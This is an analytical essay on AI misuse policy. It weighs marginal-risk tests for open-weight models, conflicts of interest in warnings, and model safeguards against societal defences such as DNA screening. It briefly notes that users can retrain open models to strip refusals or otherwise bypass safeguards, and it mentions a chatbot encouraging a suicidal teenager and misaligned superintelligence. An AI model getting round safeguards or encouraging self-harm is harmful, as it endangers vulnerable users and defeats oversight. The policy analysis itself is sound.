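By November 2026 the sceptics were conceding a lot about the technology. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to stay widely available. They also take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, though in their own tests expert reviewers firmly rejected papers written by AI agents. They still think the pace of human and organisational change will determine how fast society is transformed. But they now call for defences outside the models to "become central", so they disagree with people who fear misuse mainly about how to prevent it.

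The useful measurement is the time between a model gaining an ability and criminals using it. For cyberattacks, this seems to be months, given how fast reported attacks by agents grew between 2024 and 2026. For biological weapons, there is no known attack to measure it from.

### What people could already do without AI

Criminals had search engines before they had chatbots, and poisoners had books, so only AI's marginal risk should count against it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this objection into a test for open-weight models. A study that claims such a model is dangerous should:

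1. say who would misuse it, how, and with what resources
2. describe how much of this harm already happens
3. describe the existing defences
4. give evidence of what the model adds
5. consider how easily new defences could deal with the addition
6. state its assumptions and uncertainties.

They applied the test to seven studies, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found six incomplete. They added that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong.

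Some uses of AI do add risk by this test. Kapoor and colleagues applied it to two examples and judged that open models added little risk in the search for software flaws, where hackers had long had automated tools. But they found considerable added risk from fake sexual images of real people. Older software could also produce such images, but open models had made it much easier for unskilled people to target a particular person.

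Later research partly meets the test. Most trials of biological uplift now include a comparison group with only the internet, so there is good evidence of what models add to written work and much weaker evidence of what they add in a laboratory. But participants faced none of the defences a real attacker would. The persuasion experiments come closer to meeting the test, because they compared AI with professional canvassers, whom a charity or a campaign might otherwise hire.

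Kapoor and colleagues' 2024 conclusion about software flaws has held up less well. They knew of no evidence that criminals had used open models to automate the search for flaws. They also assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. Since then, criminals have run automated attacks, some of which relied partly on open-weight models, and the assumption that defenders will invest looks doubtful for a school.

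Most of the biology trials used closed models, often with their safeguards removed. Their results suggest what an equally good open model might add, but they don't measure the effect of the open models people can download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still don't systematically compare open models with existing tools and closed models. It also warns that a comparison made at release can't establish how much harm a model will eventually do, because users can later retrain it in ways that weaken its safeguards.

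Judging each model by what it adds can also excuse every developer for a risk that they created together. Suppose five developers release equally capable open-weight models in the same month. Each can truthfully report that its model adds almost nothing, since anyone could use one of the other four, even though the five together might add a lot. The test still works well for judging whether AI has made an attack easier.

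A trial could answer much of this objection by giving one group an open-weight model, a second group a closed model with its safeguards on, and a third only the internet. If the first group did no better than the third, the sceptics would be right about that task, at least for the models available at the time.

### Who gives the warnings

Much of the alarm about AI comes from companies that sell it, and the rich ones would benefit from rules that only they could afford to follow. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) describes a public debate between factions, some motivated by potential revenue and others by concerns about national security. In *Who Owns the Machines?* (2026), the software engineer Duncan accuses a handful of companies of using fear to lock everyone else out of the technology.

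A motive for making a claim doesn't make the claim false, and in this case the motives conflict. A company may gain if fear leads to rules that burden its smaller rivals, but it also needs customers and regulators to believe that its product is safe enough to use, so its reports could overstate or understate the danger. Duncan himself thinks cheap AI-powered hacking of fragile infrastructure is a serious worry, so he accepts one of the three routes to harm.

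If we ignored everything that AI companies report about their own models, the case about cyberattacks would still have fairly good support. RAND ran its own test of an attacking agent, and the records of the amateur who broke into 14 companies came from the owner of a server he had taken over. Most of the persuasion research would also remain. The biological case would lose the most support, because much of the evidence that 2026 models help trained scientists comes from Anthropic's own trials and records, and Active Site's independent trial of novices was inconclusive.

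Outside researchers could settle how far to trust the companies by repeating their trials with full access to the same models. Bettelheim and Owens report growing calls for the US government to review new models and set safety standards, instead of consulting with the companies voluntarily. Tom Inglesby told them the public needs to know that somebody is reviewing the most powerful models for serious national security risks.

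Another complaint is that warnings about catastrophe draw attention away from the harm AI is already doing. Sinha (2026) wrote in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* that safety concerns had "completely hijacked" discussion of AI that September, and that this had happened at least once a year since an open letter called for a pause in 2023. In Sinha's view, talk of superintelligent machines escaping human control misdirects public concern.

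There is some evidence against this complaint. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three survey experiments with more than 10,000 people. Reading about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. However, the complaint could still be right about politicians, because legislatures have limited time. Researchers could test this by checking whether each wave of alarm is followed by fewer bills and smaller budgets for present harms.

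For an AI that only communicates, concerns about present and future harms overlap more than this objection implies. A hospital that fixes security flaws in its computers protects its patients from criminals today as well as from any future AI.

### Limits at the model and limits in the world

People who disagree about all these objections still have to decide where to try to stop the harm. A developer can limit what its model does or who may use it. Alternatively, banks, DNA suppliers, hospitals and others can make it harder to do damage with what a model has written.

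| Harm | Limits at the model | Limits in the world |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Refusals, closing criminals' accounts | Delayed payments, identity checks |
| Biological attack | Filters, access only for verified scientists | Screening of DNA orders, disease monitoring, vaccines |
| Cyberattack | Giving defenders the strongest models first | Software repairs, backups |
| Encouraging a suicidal user | Training the model to respond safely | Help from friends and doctors |

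In a passage that the AI Futures Project quotes, Narayanan and Kapoor compare trying to make an AI that nobody can misuse to "trying to make a computer that cannot be used for bad things". Their example is phishing, where a criminal's request to the model looks much like an honest one. An email provider is better placed than the model to detect phishing, because it can see who sent the message and how many other people received it. If the message still gets through, browsers can block the fake website.

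Filters on a model suit dangerous biology much better than they suit emails or computer code, which nearly everybody needs, because a filter on a specialised subject wrongly stops far fewer people. Suppose 100 million people use the model and ten of them are planning an attack. A filter that catches 90% of attackers and wrongly stops 1% of everyone else would catch nine attackers and stop about a million innocent people. If it covered only a specialised subject that 10,000 people ask about, including the ten attackers, it would catch the same nine and stop about 100 innocent people.

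Account checks could help the 100 innocent people, who might be able to show that they work in a laboratory. According to Bettelheim and Owens, Anthropic concluded from its cases of worrying research that protecting such material will "require account and institutional signals to verify user legitimacy". Such a check can confirm who someone is without revealing what they intend. Some of the scientists in those cases had the backing of genuine institutions, which were part of what worried Anthropic.

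Users who try hard enough can also bypass a model's safeguards.

The AI Futures Project objects that defences borrowed from ordinary computer security won't stop a superintelligent AI. It compares them to using a good password against Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. The group says it is better if such an opponent doesn't want to harm you, so developers have to make sure the AI has the right aims. This is a reasonable argument about misalignment, but it has little bearing on filters and account checks, which exist to stop human users. The group also agrees that outside controls are valuable while AI remains close to human ability.

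### Models that nobody can recall

Open-weight models weaken every safeguard applied at the model, since their developers can't monitor how they are used or recall them. Kapoor and colleagues point out that users can also retrain these models to remove their refusals. A company that hosts an open model has some control, since it knows which model it is running and could watch for misuse, but an attacker with suitable hardware can run the model without a host.

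How much this matters depends on how good the open models are. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan say publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. They contrast AI with nuclear weapons, which governments can restrict by controlling enriched uranium. The main techniques for building AI are already public, so governments have no equivalent material to control, and a breakthrough that made training cheaper could undo years of restrictions.

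A delay of a few months can still be valuable if defenders use it, for example to repair software before criminals get a model that finds the same flaws. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this and don't object much to voluntary testing before release. They are more worried that governments would have to keep adding restrictions to make up for the constant leaks. Controls on chips might lead to licences for models, then a ban on open weights, and perhaps limits on where researchers may travel. They cite the American government's abandoned attempt to restrict encryption software, which later made online banking possible.

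Restricting open models would also have drawbacks. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patients' records to an AI company, and outside researchers can examine open models for faults. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their test measures only the added risk and gives no way to weigh it against benefits like these.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a compromise in which a model's openness depends on its results in safety tests. A cautious developer might then release a weaker model openly and require an account to use a stronger one. But an attacker needs only one capable model from a developer who doesn't adopt this approach.

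### What intermediaries make possible

The argument relies on intermediaries, which is also the best case for placing limits outside the model. Banks and DNA suppliers can refuse a request, and owners can repair their computers, whichever model the attacker used.

Kapoor and Narayanan suggest several such measures besides order screening, including tracking who has access to dangerous materials and asking trusted experts to look for gaps in the controls. The history of the internet gives some support to this approach. Early computer worms did billions of dollars of damage, and for a while 15-year-olds could bring down the largest shopping sites. The response was mostly better browsers, faster security fixes and rewards for people who reported flaws, and almost nobody lost access to the internet.

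However, these measures need many people to act, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government has been bad at organising this. They see it as an advantage that resilience (the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it) imposes no costs on AI companies. A school that has to pay for better security because of someone else's product might disagree. A tax or an insurance requirement could shift some of the cost to the developers.

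Safeguards outside the model also work less well when there are few steps between the text and the harm. If a chatbot encourages a suicidal teenager at night, there is no payment to delay or order to screen. The model's response may be the only protection available in time.

The same model can therefore be much more dangerous in one place than in another. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) argues that testing a model before release has limited power to predict risk, and proposes also assessing how vulnerable and resilient a country is. A government that relied only on the developer's test results could miss that its hospitals had no working backups.

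### The case for doing both

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Jamie Bernardi, Gabriel Mukobi and colleagues argue that controlling which models exist and who can use them gets harder as more developers appear, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones. They conclude that society should also reduce the harm that a given ability does once it has spread. They call this adaptation a "crucial complement" to changing the models, so they still want developers to keep their safeguards.

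An example with invented numbers shows why the weaker approach can still be worth keeping. Suppose safeguards on closed models stop 80% of the attackers who use them, but half of all attackers use open-weight models instead. The safeguards stop only 40% of all attackers. If outside defences stop 80% of the rest, 12% of attackers get through. With only the outside defences, 20% would get through, and with only the safeguards, 60% would.

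The real benefit of combining the two defences is probably smaller, because they are likely to fail against the same people. An attacker who knows enough to switch to an open model is also more likely to find a DNA supplier that doesn't screen its orders. Safeguards on closed models mainly stop people who are careless or easily discouraged, so the attackers who reach the outside defences are more capable than average.

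Few AI researchers would object to both making models safer and preparing society for them, but they have put much more effort into the models. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* argues that there are ambitious and concrete plans for building and aligning AI, but little discussion of how to prepare society for it. Some governments have started this preparation. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a team at the institute that works on measures for regulators, researchers and groups of users as well as AI companies. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026*, a set of international research priorities, has a chapter on societal resilience alongside its chapters on building trustworthy systems and controlling them.
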